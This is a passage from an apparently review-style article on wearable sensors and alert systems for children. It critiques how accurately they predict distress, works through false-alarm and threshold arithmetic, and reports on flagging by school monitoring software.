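The wider literature is thin. Romani and colleagues found 13 studies with 188 participants in total, but only five built predictive models, and three of those five used the same 20 inpatients. One of those three reached an AUC of 0.98, which the reviewers attributed to overfitting, meaning the model had learned the peculiarities of its training data instead of a pattern that holds for other people. Simpler signals gave mixed results. Two studies that measured only heart rate, in three and four children, found no consistent link with outbursts, but a study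 of 36 adults found that skin conductance began to rise about 20 minutes before aggression.

Newer work by Kartha and colleagues and by the Vanderbilt group avoids some of these faults, but it also covers only detection. *Wearable Sensors for Ensuring Sports Safety in Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Arbili, Rokach and Cohen, 2025) reports that systems giving real-time alerts were mostly prototypes, with problems of comfort and fragile hardware. *Development and validation of a system for the prediction of challenging behaviors* (Zwilling, Romano and colleagues, 2022) describes plans to go further, with a sensor shirt that warns carers a minute before the behaviour occurs. The protocol tests the finished system on one autistic adult for seven days, with no comparison period. This could show whether the shirt is bearable and the alerts arrive, but it is unlikely to show whether the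 alerts prevent challenging behaviour or harm.

### How five boys produced 99% accuracy

A widely cited result comes from a study of five autistic boys aged 7 to 10, who wore wristbands while they played with toys, a small humanoid robot and a furry robotic seal. The best model classified the boys' behaviour as challenging or not with 99% accuracy. *Pediatric social robotics in ASD* (Grewal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) warns that this result may reflect overfitting, and the details of the study support that warning.

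Accuracy is a poor measure when the event is rare. Challenging behaviour took up between 1.7% and 18.2% of each session, so a program that labelled every moment "not challenging" would have been right 82% to 98% of the time without detecting anything. The actual model caught 99% of the challenging readings, but 12% of the readings it flagged were not challenging, and the test was probably too easy.

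The test was probably easy because a great many readings came from only 17 episodes across all the sessions. The researchers processed the signals at 64 readings a second, so a ten-second episode yields 640 readings, each almost identical to its neighbours. They held back 30% of the data for testing, but unless that 30% came from separate episodes, the model had already been trained on most of each episode it was tested on. The Vanderbilt group's near-perfect score under random splitting arose in the same way.

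It is better to test a model on a child whose data were not used to train it. Romani and colleagues describe a study of seven children that combined a camera, a motion-sensing garment and a wristband. Models fitted to individual children reached 98.5% accuracy, but accuracy was 82% when the researchers tested the model on a new child. These researchers, too, may have overestimated accuracy, because they apparently chose the model's inputs using the test data.

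The model in the five-boy study also gave no advance warning. It recognised behaviour that was already under way, which a teacher in the room can usually do without a sensor.

A larger sample does not help if the labels are wrong. Deng and Rattadilok (2022), in *A Sensor and Machine Learning-Based Sensory Management Recommendation System for Children*, reported 98.8% accuracy in detecting stress, using 521 recordings from 35 autistic children. Two specialists judged the children's stress in only 222 of the recordings. The researchers based the final labels on the situation: low stress for a child relaxing in a moderate room, moderate stress for one doing tasks there, and high stress for one doing tasks in an extreme room (too hot, loud or bright, for example). A child who stayed calm while doing tasks in a loud room would still be labelled highly stressed. Because the system also measured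 temperature, noise and light, a model with access to those readings could score very well by recognising the room, while learning little about the child.

### What the devices that act have shown

Detection matters only if something useful follows from it. The table sets out six kinds of device that complete the loop.

| Device | Trigger | Action | Comparison | Tested in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tantrum-alert watch | Child's heart rate averages 105 to 129 over ten minutes | Alerts the parent's phone | Same therapy and watch, no tantrum alerts | 50 children aged 3 to 7 |
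| Gait cueing | Leg movements typical of freezing, or each step | Plays a rhythm or vibrates | Moving without cues | Adults |
| Adaptive deep brain stimulation | Brain activity linked to symptoms | Raises or lowers stimulation | Constant stimulation | Adults |
| NightWare | Heart rate and movement during sleep | Vibrates on the wrist | Same watch without vibration | Adults |
| Earinter | Too few chews between swallows | Speaks a prompt in the ear | Same earbuds without prompts | 14 young adults |
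| Superpower Glass | Facial expression of a person in view | Tells the child the emotion | Usual therapy alone | 71 children aged 6 to 12 |

### A watch that warns the parent

The tantrum-alert watch is the device most like the classroom wristband, although it alerts an adult and does nothing to the child. *Feasibility of Digital Augmentation of Parent-Child Interaction Therapy* (Romanowicz, Saliba and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 50 children with disruptive behaviour to therapy with or without the alerts. In this therapy, parents practise positive attention, ignoring minor misbehaviour and safe discipline. The alerts prompted parents to attend to the child and use these skills before a tantrum developed. Parents opened the alerts in a median of four seconds.

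Tantrums lasted 10.4 minutes on average in the alert group and 22.1 minutes in the comparison group. The groups did not differ significantly on standard behaviour questionnaires, but the trial was too small to rule out a difference. It was mainly meant to test whether children would keep the watch on, and they wore it about three-quarters of the time.

The difference in duration should be interpreted cautiously because parents timed and logged the tantrums themselves. Parents with alerts logged 573 tantrums among the 26 children who began therapy, or 22 per child, while the others logged 359 among 20 children, or 18 per child. The alerts therefore did not reduce the number of recorded tantrums. They may have led parents to log brief upsets they would otherwise have ignored, which alone would lower the average duration. However, extra entries cannot explain the whole difference, because they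 can only increase the total time. Multiplying number by average length gives roughly 3.8 hours of tantrums per child with alerts and 6.6 hours without. Some real benefit is plausible, and a larger trial should test it.

The watch's false-alarm rate is unknown. Parents logged 326 tantrums after an alert, but the published results do not give the number of alerts. Many may well have been false. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Wearable Devices in Pediatric Clinical Care* describes the pilot study that produced the heart-rate rule, which involved ten psychiatric inpatients aged 7 to 10. In that group the model had a false-positive rate of about 7%, and a heart rate above 129 beats per minute usually meant that the child was playing. The trial then applied the rule's limits of 105 to 129 to children aged 3 to 7, whose hearts beat faster. For a three-year-old, those limits overlap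 the ordinary waking range.

The trial also excluded children with severe intellectual disability and children with both autism and severe language impairment. These children would be least able to object to such a system. Only five autistic children took part, all in the alert group.

### Cues and brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease

More than half of people with Parkinson's disease develop freezing of gait, in which the feet suddenly feel glued to the floor, according to Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Flexible Sensing Ecosystems for Parkinson’s Disease*. A regular beat or vibration often helps them start walking again. People tend to get used to constant cues, which then lose their effect, so designers have a reason to build devices that detect freezing and give cues only when necessary.

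In 2010, Marc Bächlin and colleagues reported an early wearable system for people with Parkinson's disease who freeze while walking. When movement sensors on the legs and waist detected freezing, the system played a rhythmic sound through headphones. In tests with ten patients, it had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 82%. Most of the patients found the cue helpful. An unnecessary cue meant a few seconds of ticking, which an adult who knows what the sound is for can ignore.

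Later devices use vibration. In a 2018 study by Martina Mancini and colleagues, 43 people with Parkinson's disease, 25 of whom had freezing, turned on the spot for a minute at a time. They did this with no cue, with a metronome, and with wrist units that vibrated in step with their own feet. Both cues reduced freezing. This supports cueing, but gives less support to sensing each person's steps, because a plain metronome also helped. The study measured an immediate effect in a laboratory, so it could not show whether people fall less at home.

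The case for devices that adjust their output to what they measure is stronger in deep brain stimulation. A surgeon places electrodes in the brain, and a pulse generator under the skin of the chest normally stimulates at a constant level. An adaptive version measures a brain rhythm of about 13 to 30 cycles per second, which tends to strengthen when stiffness and slowness are worse, and adjusts the stimulation to match.

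In 2013, Simon Little and colleagues compared adaptive with constant deep brain stimulation in eight patients with Parkinson's disease. Assessors who did not know which was running rated movement 27% better with the adaptive version, which was switched on for less than half as long. Bursts of stimulation at random times worked less well than the adaptive version, so intermittent stimulation alone did not explain the gain, and the timing mattered. Few studies of other behaviour or movement devices have included a random-timing comparison, though a wristband study could easily do so by giving the same number of vibrations at random moments.

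Adaptive stimulation has since been tested in daily life. Carina Oehrn and colleagues (2024) ran a blinded randomised comparison in four patients at home, and adaptive stimulation roughly halved the time they spent with their most troublesome symptom. In a 2025 trial by Helen Bronte-Stewart and colleagues, 68 patients who were already doing well on constant stimulation switched to adaptive stimulation. Depending on the adaptive mode, 79% or 91% met a target for hours of good movement without troublesome involuntary movements. That trial did not randomly assign patients to adaptive or constant stimulation, so it is stronger evidence that adaptive stimulation is tolerable and controls symptoms than that it works better than constant stimulation.

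An error in brain stimulation is more serious than an unwanted sound. Too much stimulation can cause involuntary movements or slurred speech, and too little brings the symptoms back. The implant also requires brain surgery. The participants were adults who could describe these effects and ask a clinician to change the settings.

### Interrupting nightmares and fast eating

NightWare runs on an Apple Watch and learns the wearer's usual heart rate and movement during sleep. When the readings suggest a nightmare, the watch vibrates, more strongly if necessary, until the signs subside. The vibration is meant to disturb the dream without fully waking the sleeper. The FDA authorised it in 2020 for people aged 22 and over who have nightmare disorder or nightmares from post-traumatic stress disorder.

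The agency relied on a 30-day randomised trial with 70 patients. Sleep scores improved both in the group whose watches vibrated and in the group whose watches did not, but they improved more in the first. Neither group showed a change in daytime sleepiness or suicidal thinking, the harms that the trial looked for. In the results published in 2023, the difference in sleep quality was statistically significant only among people who had worn the watch on at least half the nights. This subgroup is weaker evidence than the full comparison, because people who sleep better may also be more willing to keep wearing a watch. Since sleep also improved with watches that never vibrated, improvements reported for any device in this section could be partly due to attention, expectation or the passing of a bad month.

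False positives are as hard to count here as with the classroom wristband, and a sleeper who remembers no dream cannot say whether the device was wrong to intervene.

*Earinter* (Fang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for people who eat too fast. It detects the vibrations of chewing with the sensor that ordinary earbuds use to pick up the wearer's voice through bone. A phone then works out how many times the person chews between swallows. If the number is low, the earbud plays a prompt such as "Slow down."

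Fourteen fast eaters, with an average age of 23.5, used Earinter in a 13-day study. Each person ate some meals with prompts and others with only the sensing on, in an order that varied between people. With the prompts, they chewed more per swallow and ate more slowly. There were signs that the effect carried over to days when the prompts were off. The study did not show weight loss, and participants could tell when the system was speaking to them.

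Earinter might speak when it shouldn't because of how it detects swallowing. The earbuds often miss the faint sound of a swallow, so the software counts one whenever the gap between chews exceeds 0.8 seconds. Someone who pauses mid-mouthful to answer a friend could therefore be recorded as swallowing early, after too few chews. The estimated number of chews per swallow was off by 3.65 on average, and several participants normally chewed only 11 to 18 times before swallowing.

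In a pilot study by Fang and colleagues, ten people received prompts at least 10, 20 or 30 seconds apart and rated their annoyance from 1 to 5. The average rating fell from 3.0 at the shortest gap to 2.3 at the longest, so the final system waits at least 30 seconds between prompts, even if the person is still eating fast. In another pilot, one person mistook a neutral chime for a phone notification, and participants found a "failure" jingle uncomfortable. The participants were healthy adults who could explain what bothered them. The main study did not knowingly enrol anyone with an eating disorder, and its results do not support using such prompts on a child who finds meals difficult.

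Grewal and colleagues make the general point that safety data from adults do not apply to children without separate testing, partly because children's senses differ from adults' in what they can tolerate. A six-year-old whose watch keeps waking them may only become more tired and irritable, and another device could then register this as distress.

### Telling a child what a face expresses

Superpower Glass is one of the few devices in this field tested in a randomised trial with autistic children. The child wears smart glasses with a small camera. Software classifies the expression of a person in view, and the glasses show or speak a cue such as "happy". The cue gives information about the other person, and the child decides how to use it.

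Catalin Voss and colleagues published the trial in 2019. They assigned 31 children to a comparison group and 40 to use the glasses at home for 20 minutes, four times a week, for six weeks. Both groups received behavioural therapy. On a standard measure of everyday social skills, the children with glasses gained 4.58 points more than the comparison group. The other three main measures also favoured the glasses, but those differences were not statistically significant.

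The result is encouraging, but the comparison children had no dummy glasses, and the social-skills scores came from parents who knew which group their child was in. Families with glasses also spent extra time practising together, which might help regardless of what the software displayed. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for the combination of glasses, games and family time than for the automatic cues alone. Wrong cues are also a risk, because a child who has difficulty reading faces may not notice the error and may learn it.

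### Which behaviours should a device try to stop?

People disagree about which of a child's own movements a device should correct. This dispute does not apply to Superpower Glass, which does not correct the child's movements, but it does apply to devices that do. The study of five boys counted arm-flapping as challenging behaviour, along with head-banging and kicking.

Many autistic people object to attempts to stop their repetitive movements, known as stimming, because the movements help them cope. In interviews and group discussions published by Steven Kapp and colleagues in 2019, about 30 autistic adults described stimming as a way to calm themselves or contain overwhelming feelings. They opposed treatment that aims to eliminate it. If they are right, a pupil who starts flapping their hands in a noisy corridor is already trying to cope, and a device that vibrates to interrupt the movement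 could add to their distress.

Research on masking, the effort to hide autistic traits to fit in, adds to this concern. *Multimodal evidence and technology−enabled accommodations for autistic adults* (Ruttenberg, 2026) reviews studies that link masking to depression, anxiety, burnout and suicidal thinking. A study of twins also found higher long-term levels of the stress hormone cortisol in those who masked more. These are associations in adults, and none of the studies tested a device. The findings undermine the assumption that less visible stimming means less distress, but they do not prove that prompts would harm a child.

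A device can also single out autistic children by treating typical behaviour as correct. *Development and evaluation of robotic detection technology for assessing autism* describes a storytelling robot that prompts children when it detects unusual gaze or repetitive movements. Autistic children received significantly more prompts than other children. The researchers built the robot for assessment, so they were looking for a difference between the groups. A device for daily use that followed the same rule would interrupt autistic children more often than others, whether or not anything was wrong.

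Some repetitive behaviour, however, causes injury, so failing to intervene can also harm a child. In the Northeastern group's hospital study, staff recorded about eight episodes of self-injury per hour of observation. Ruttenberg, who defends autistic people's authority over their own needs, also counts self-injury among the genuine clinical needs that call for active support.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Hand-flapping and head-banging are both repetitive, but only head-banging is likely to cause injury, so harm is a better criterion than repetition for choosing which behaviours to target. A developer could label the two separately and leave harmless stimming out of the targets. Behaviour that both soothes and injures, such as picking at the skin until it bleeds, is still difficult to handle, because blocking it may protect the skin but take away the relief unless the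 child has a safer way to get it.

Even when everyone agrees on which behaviour to target, the right response depends on its cause. Behaviour analysts try to establish whether the behaviour gets the person attention, a wanted object, escape from a task, or a sensation that is rewarding in itself. Romani and colleagues note that treatments designed around that purpose tend to work better. A wristband's sensors do not detect the purpose. One pupil may hit his head to get away from a worksheet and need a way to ask for a break, while another may do it because of an earache and need a doctor, yet both may show the same rise in pulse. Automatic shock devices react only to the blow, so they give both pupils the same response.

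For self-injury, this is a reason for a device to alert an adult who knows the child rather than act on the child directly. Romani and colleagues give the example of a child whose outbursts usually win attention. With five or ten seconds' warning, a carer could prompt the child to ask for attention, or give it. No current wristband has been shown to provide that warning reliably, and the carer would have to be close enough to respond in time.

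## How often will the system act when it should not?

Even an accurate wristband would usually vibrate at the wrong moment, because distress is rare compared with the number of predictions the band makes. A band that makes one prediction a minute makes 360 in a six-hour school day. Suppose the pupil has two episodes that day and, to keep the count simple, that the band should vibrate at just one reading before each. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, it will vibrate correctly 0.90 × 2 = 1.8 times on average and wrongly 0.05 × 358 = 17.9 times, so only about 9% of its vibrations will be correct.

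That 9% is the band's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are right. It depends partly on the base rate, which is how common the event is among the readings. Here that is 2 in 360, or about 0.6%.

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The table keeps the sensitivity at 0.90 and varies the rest.

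| Episodes | Specificity | Right vibrations a day | Wrong vibrations a day | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a day | 95% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 9% |
| 2 a day | 99% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 33% |
| 2 a day | 99.5% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 50% |
| 20 a day | 95% | 18 | 17 | 51% |
| 1 a week | 95% | 0.2 | 18 | 1% |

The band would need a specificity of about 99.5% for half of its vibrations to be correct. Better sensitivity hardly helps, since even if the band caught every episode, only 10% of its vibrations would be correct. Developers can also make the positive predictive value look better by changing what counts as correct. If all five minutes before an episode count as correct times to vibrate, the value rises to 34%, but the pupil still feels 17 or 18 wrong vibrations.

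These assumptions are optimistic about the band's accuracy. If the model's scores for calm and pre-distress readings form two bell curves of equal width, a sensitivity of 0.90 with a specificity of 0.95 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98. The Northeastern group's hospital model reached 0.80. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a model with that AUC would catch about 32% of episodes at a specificity of 0.95, and about 8% at 0.995.

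The wrong vibrations would also be unevenly spaced. A pupil who has just run upstairs still has a fast pulse a minute later, so a model that is wrong at 10:14 will probably be wrong at 10:15 too. The average would still be 17.9, but the pupil might get three wrong vibrations on a quiet day and forty on sports day, many of them in a row.

### What seizure alarms show

Some of the best measurements of false alarms in children come from epilepsy research, because researchers can compare each alarm with video or a brain recording. Van Westrhenen, Lazeron and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal nocturnal seizure detection in children with epilepsy*, tested NightWatch, an armband that measures pulse and movement and alerts a carer at night. Fifty-three children aged 4 to 16 used it at home for two months. The armband detected 492 of 552 major seizures (89%) and gave 1,642 false alarms. Among children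 who had seizures, the median share of alarms that were correct (the positive predictive value) was 24%, with a range from 3% to 94%. Nurses watched only 5% of the nights in full and otherwise relied on alarms, parents' diaries and video software, so they may have overlooked some seizures that the armband also missed.

The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on the base rate of seizures, so a single figure for the device would have misled the families of two of the children. A 14-year-old boy and a 7-year-old girl each had about one false alarm per 20 hours of wear. But 75% of the boy's alarms were right, compared with 3% of the girl's, because he had 147 major seizures during the trial and she had one.

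Children with learning disabilities had a median of 0.05 false alarms an hour, more than twice the median of 0.02 for the other children. They may also be less able to complain about false alarms. The trial excluded children with movement disorders, who would probably have had even more.

False alarms are harder to avoid during the day, because children move about. Onorati, Regalia and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Study of a Multimodal Convulsive Seizure Detection Wearable System*, tested a wristband on 152 hospital patients. Several of the researchers worked for its maker, Empatica. Patients aged 6 to 20 had 1.26 false alarms a day and adults had 0.57. The wristband detected 34 of the younger group's 35 convulsive seizures, but only 14% of that group's alarms were for real seizures. None of the false alarms came during rest. Children usually move more at school than on a hospital ward,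 so a school day might well produce more false alarms.

Both devices gave roughly one false alarm for every 17 to 19 hours that children wore them. If each minute counts as one decision, that is a specificity of about 99.9%. Most of their alarms were still false because seizures are rare. The younger hospital patients had one convulsive seizure per 113 hours. The imagined classroom band, with three wrong vibrations an hour, would make more than 50 times as many errors as either device. It would also far exceed the FDA's limit of fewer than two false alarms a day for the Empatica wristband.

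The errors also cluster in practice. *Temporal Divergence of True and False Alarms in Pediatric Nocturnal Seizure Monitoring* (Shahbakhti, Bosch and colleagues, 2026) combined the NightWatch home trial with an earlier one and analysed 2,876 alarms from 65 children. Of these alarms, 26% were true. There were about 1.5 false alarms for each true one between 9 and 10 in the evening, and about seven between 8 and 9 in the morning, when many children are awake or waking.

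### When is acting worth the risk?

A positive predictive value of 9% may be acceptable for one action and indefensible for another. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when action is needed, *H* the harm of acting when it isn't, and *p* the probability that it is needed. The expected benefit of acting is *p* × *B*, and the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *H*. Acting is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which rearranges to *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

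Medicine has long used this rule to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* credits the classic version to Pauker and Kassirer. The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out the values that an existing threshold implies. As *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains, treating everyone with a risk of 5% or more implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating unnecessarily. Likewise, a developer who sets the wristband to vibrate at a predicted probability of 0.6 has assumed that an unneeded vibration does 1.5 times as much harm as a needed one does good, which seems far too cautious for a gentle vibration.

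Suppose a mild, unneeded vibration does 1 unit of harm and a timely one brings 10 units of benefit. The threshold is 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%. Over the school day described above, the band would bring 18 units of benefit and 17.9 of harm, so the pupil would be no better off for wearing it. A better rule would drop the alarms whose own probability is below 9%. For a pupil who finds vibration painful, *H* might be 10, and the threshold would rise to 50%.

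A call to the police is very different, because an unneeded visit could terrify the child, lead to restraint and damage trust in the school. False alarms from school monitoring software have already involved pupils. If the harm of an unneeded call is 300 units and the benefit of a needed one is 100, the threshold is 75%. But the benefit should be measured against the next best option, and a teacher can usually handle a distressed ten-year-old. If the police add only 10 units to what the teacher could do, the threshold rises to 97%. With a positive predictive value of 9%, ten out of eleven calls would be mistakes.

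The units are judgements, and reasonable people will disagree about them. *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that the balance between the two errors varies between clinicians and between patients. A pupil who cannot describe how the vibration feels cannot supply a value for *H*, so an adult has to estimate it from the pupil's behaviour. It would be sensible to start with a high estimate and lower it only if the pupil tolerates the vibration well.

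### Why the probability must be right for this child

The threshold is useful only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. AUC depends only on how the model ranks readings, so it does not measure calibration. Halving every probability, for example, would leave AUC unchanged.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two heart disease models that had almost the same AUC (0.771 and 0.776) in a study of 2 million British patients, although one overestimated risk. At a treatment threshold of 20%, that model would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the well-calibrated model would have selected 110.

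A common cause of such errors is a change in the base rate between the place where developers train a model and the place where people use it. Hospital staff in the Northeastern group's study recorded about 13 episodes an hour, whereas the classroom pupil has one every three hours. Developers can also create the problem by training on equal numbers of calm and pre-distress readings so that the model sees enough of the rare kind. A probability of 0.7 from such a model means odds of 7 to 3 when both kinds of reading are equally common. In the classroom, where there are 2 pre-distress readings for every 358 calm ones, the same evidence gives a probability of about 1.3%, so a vibration based on it would be wrong almost every time.

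Developers can correct this for the average pupil, but the correction may not be right for any individual pupil. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance of distress after certain readings from two pupils, but distress follows 1% of the time for one pupil and 19% of the time for the other. If both contribute equal numbers of these readings, the prediction is perfectly calibrated across the two. With a threshold of 9%, the band vibrates for both pupils, although it should vibrate only for the second.

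Van Calster and colleagues describe four levels of calibration, from a correct overall average to a correct probability for every combination of inputs. They call the strictest level utopian. Even a reliable calibration curve, which compares predicted with actual rates, may need at least 200 people who had the event and 200 who did not. If that figure is applied loosely to one child, collecting 200 episodes would take 100 school days at two a day, or about four years at one a week. By then, the child's resting pulse and behaviour would have changed.

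Fitting only the threshold to the individual needs less data. *Ictal autonomic changes as a tool for seizure detection*, a systematic review, describes an algorithm that adapted to each child after five seizures. On recordings of 107 night-time seizures in 28 children, it gave fewer false alarms than a version that did not adapt. A similar system for distress would first need someone to observe and log five episodes.

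Jeppesen, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone*, set each patient's threshold from the first 24 hours of heart recordings. They used the detector only for patients whose heart activity changed during their first recorded seizure, fewer than half of the total. Among those patients, it caught 90.5% of seizures, with a median of 1.1 false alarms a day. Four recordings produced 65 of the 90 false alarms. Two of those four patients had skipped the exercise-bike task on the first day, which may have left their thresholds too low. A school fitting a wristband could likewise include vigorous play in the set-up period, and avoid using the band on pupils whose signals do not change with distress.

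### Harm that builds up

The threshold formula treats each vibration as a separate event, but the eighteenth wrong vibration of the day is probably worse than the first. Suppose the first does 1 unit of harm and each later one does 10% more than the one before. Eighteen wrong vibrations then do about 46 units of harm instead of 18. By the eighteenth, *H* has risen to about 5, so the threshold for acting should have risen from 9% to 34%.

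False alarms can also reduce the benefit of the band. A pupil who feels the same buzz many times a day may stop noticing it (habituation), so it no longer prompts the calming routine when it is needed. The pupil may also stop trusting the band, or the adults who insist on it. A more serious possibility is learned helplessness, in which a person who has repeatedly failed to stop something unpleasant gives up trying, even when they could succeed. A child who cannot switch off the band or explain that it is wrong seems to be at particular risk. The studies of distress prediction used only recordings, so they could not detect any of these effects.

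There is more evidence about adults who receive alarms. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that needed no action. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* describes a study that filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital. Only 1.0% of alarms on the general ward and 12.9% in intensive care needed action. The table gives the estimated time nurses took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm.

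| Unneeded alarms from the same patient in the past two hours | General ward | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 7.7 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 11.5 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| 80 or more | 15.6 minutes | 8.5 minutes |

The study was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were, so it does not prove that the earlier alarms caused the delay. Some delay may also be sensible, if a nurse knows that a particular baby kicks the sensor loose. But the pattern fits laboratory experiments, in which people quickly learn to ignore unreliable alarms. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), a later study at a children's hospital, also found that under 1% of alarms needed action, and that nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond.

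Staff may also change the system to get fewer alarms. In *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi*, researchers saw nurses move the alarm limits to very high or low values, or turn the alarm off. After such changes, the sensitivity the developers measured no longer applies.

Parents seem to be more selective. *How often do caregivers attend their child* (Bosch, Leijten and Thijs, 2025) used video from the NightWatch home trial to check whether a carer came within 15 minutes of an alarm. For the median child, carers attended every true alarm and half of the false ones. Carers were much more likely to come when the seizure made a sound, so many were probably listening for seizures as well as using the alarm. Yet they attended only 64% of all true alarms, because they attended a smaller share for children with frequent seizures, and two carers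 never came.

The threshold for sending an alert also depends on how often carers respond, since an alert that nobody answers has no benefit. If carers respond to 64% of true alerts, the average benefit of a true alert falls from 10 units to 6.4. With a harm of 1 unit per false alert, the threshold then rises from 9% to 14%. Sending more alerts may make carers respond less often, in which case a developer who considers each alert separately will set the threshold too low.

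Families can still find an imperfect seizure alarm worthwhile. During the NightWatch trial, carers' average stress score fell slightly, from 8.0 to 7.1 out of 13, though their sleep and quality of life did not change significantly. Of the 22 who answered a question about keeping the device, seven wanted to keep it and eleven did not, including three who didn't because of false alarms. These parents were weighing broken sleep against the risk of a seizure that could kill their child. Missing an episode of distress in a classroom is rarely so dangerous, so a high rate of false alarms is harder to justify there.

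### Ways to reduce false alarms, and their costs

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold. When Onorati and colleagues reran their data with a stricter setting, false alarms in the younger group fell from 207 to 65, and detected seizures fell from 34 to 32 out of 35. The share of alarms that were correct rose from 14% to 33%. Missing two more convulsions is serious, but most people would accept that trade for a less dangerous event. Shahbakhti and colleagues suggest exploring thresholds that vary with the time of night or whether the child is awake. They warn that real seizures also occur in the early morning, so a less sensitive setting then could miss a life-threatening one.

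A graded response uses stronger actions at higher probabilities. The band could vibrate at a low probability and call the teacher only at a higher one. The same rule applies to each step up, using the extra benefit and extra harm of the stronger action. Suppose a vibration has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 1, while a call to the teacher has a benefit of 16 and a harm of 5, because it interrupts the lesson and draws attention to the pupil. The call adds 6 to the benefit and 4 to the harm, so it is worthwhile above 4 / (4 + 6), or 40%. Between 9% and 40%, the band should only vibrate.

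Grading the response makes errors milder without making them rarer. A child whose real episode gets a low score receives only a buzz, which may be too little help. If the designer requires the band to try every mild step before a strong one, help comes late in a fast-moving emergency. Severity matters as well as probability. A 20% chance of head-banging may justify calling the teacher when a 20% chance of tears does not.

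Another option is for the band to vibrate only after two positive readings in a row. The benefit depends heavily on whether errors repeat, as the table shows for the same school day. The last row shows a different remedy, a limit of three vibrations a day.

| Rule | Right vibrations | Wrong vibrations | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibrate at every positive reading | 1.8 | 17.9 | 9% |
| Two in a row, if errors are independent | 1.6 | 0.9 | 64% |
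| Two in a row, if 60% of errors repeat a minute later | 1.6 | 10.7 | 13% |
| First three positive readings of the day only | 0.3 | 2.7 | 9% |

Because a fast pulse lasts for several minutes, the third row is more realistic than the second. In the studies that Emezie and colleagues reviewed, the warning came only about a minute ahead, so waiting for a second reading to confirm the first could use up nearly all of that time. Spacing the readings further apart would make their errors less alike but lengthen the delay.

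Short delays can reduce alarms from signals that often dip briefly and recover. *Alarm Burden in Infants With Bronchopulmonary Dysplasia* estimated how often home oxygen monitors would sound for 20 infants with this chronic lung disease. With an alarm limit of 90% saturation and no delay, the median was 23.1 alarms in eight hours. With a limit of 80% and a 15-second delay, it was less than one. The lower limit accounts for some of that fall. It also means that a baby's oxygen must drop much further before the alarm sounds, and alarm counts cannot show whether that is safe.

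A daily limit ensures that the pupil will not feel forty vibrations on sports day, but simply stopping after three loses most of the benefit. With about 20 positive readings spread over six hours, the band would reach that limit within the first hour, on average, and respond to about 14% of the day's episodes instead of 90%. Raising the threshold after each vibration would save some vibrations for the strongest predictions, though the band could still miss a real episode late in a bad day. Once the band reaches its limit, it should alert the teacher that it has stopped.

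## What has happened when software watching children called in adults?

With school monitoring software, gun-detecting cameras and some chatbot safeguards, a model flags a message or an image, and an adult decides whether to talk to the child, call a parent or send the police. Schools credit these alerts with preventing suicides and attacks, and some alerts may well have done so. But police responding to alerts have also arrested a 13-year-old over a joke and handcuffed teenagers over a bag of Doritos. There is very little evidence on whether the software reduces suicide or violence overall.

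### How school monitoring works

Gaggle, one of the best-known monitoring programs in US schools, scans what pupils write and store on school accounts and devices, including at home. Its model looks for signs of self-harm, bullying, violence or sexual content and sends suspicious items to the company's reviewers. If a reviewer thinks an item is serious, Gaggle alerts staff the school has named, and phones them when the danger seems immediate. If nobody answers the phone, it may ask the police to check on the pupil. In most cases the school decides whether to question the pupil, tell the parents or involve the police.

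About 1,500 US school districts use Gaggle to monitor some 6 million pupils, according to Fortune (2025), which carried part of an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press. GoGuardian and Lightspeed sell similar products, and more than 7,000 schools or districts used GoGuardian's in 2021.

The software can act on things that pupils thought nobody would see. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), a later AP report, describes two pupils at a Florida arts school who typed something threatening about a teacher and then deleted it. Lightspeed's software detected it anyway, and another pupil said "they were taken away like five minutes later". That speed could have saved the teacher if the threat had been real, but it left very little time to find out what the two had meant.

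### How often school alerts are wrong

Vendors rarely publish their false-alarm rates, so the best figures come from schools' own records. Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 set off by homework, according to an AP analysis of the district's data. If Gaggle's reviewers screened these items in the usual way, both the model and a person wrongly flagged the homework.

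At best, about a third of the Lawrence alerts were right, if every alert that officials did not dismiss is counted as right. That is much better than the 9% calculated earlier for the imaginary wristband, but those 400 or so alerts could include anything from a gloomy poem to a suicide plan. The software's sensitivity is unknown, because there is no record of the pupils in crisis it missed because they typed nothing on a school account.

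In Lawrence, an automatic action made one group of false alarms harder to correct. Gaggle flagged pupils' work for a photography class as possible nudity and deleted the photos from their Google Drives before the school called the pupils to the principal's office. Pupils who had copies on their own devices used them to show that the alarm was false, but a pupil without a copy would not have had that evidence. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

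*Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, the 2025 investigation, gives figures for a second district, in Vancouver, Washington. Nearly 2,200 pupils there, about 10% of enrolment, were the subject of a Gaggle alert between October 2023 and October 2024. At the district's arts school the share was about one in four, and one pupil had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene. Software that treats fiction as a statement of intent would probably flag many pupils at an arts school, but the figures alone cannot show how many of the alerts were mistaken.

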